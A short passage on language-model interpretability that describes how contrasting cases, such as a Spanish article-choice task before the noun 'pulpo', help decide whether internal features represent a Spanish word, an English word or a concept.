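Further experiments can help decide between other rival contents when researchers can construct cases in which they differ. In the Spanish version of the article task, a model must choose between "el" and "la" before a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus). Hanna and Ameisen found that the features active beforehand respond to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. These features therefore probably do not represent the Spanish word itself, even though it will be the next noun. They may represent the English word or the animal, and pictures of octopuses could help decide between those in a model that also accepts images.
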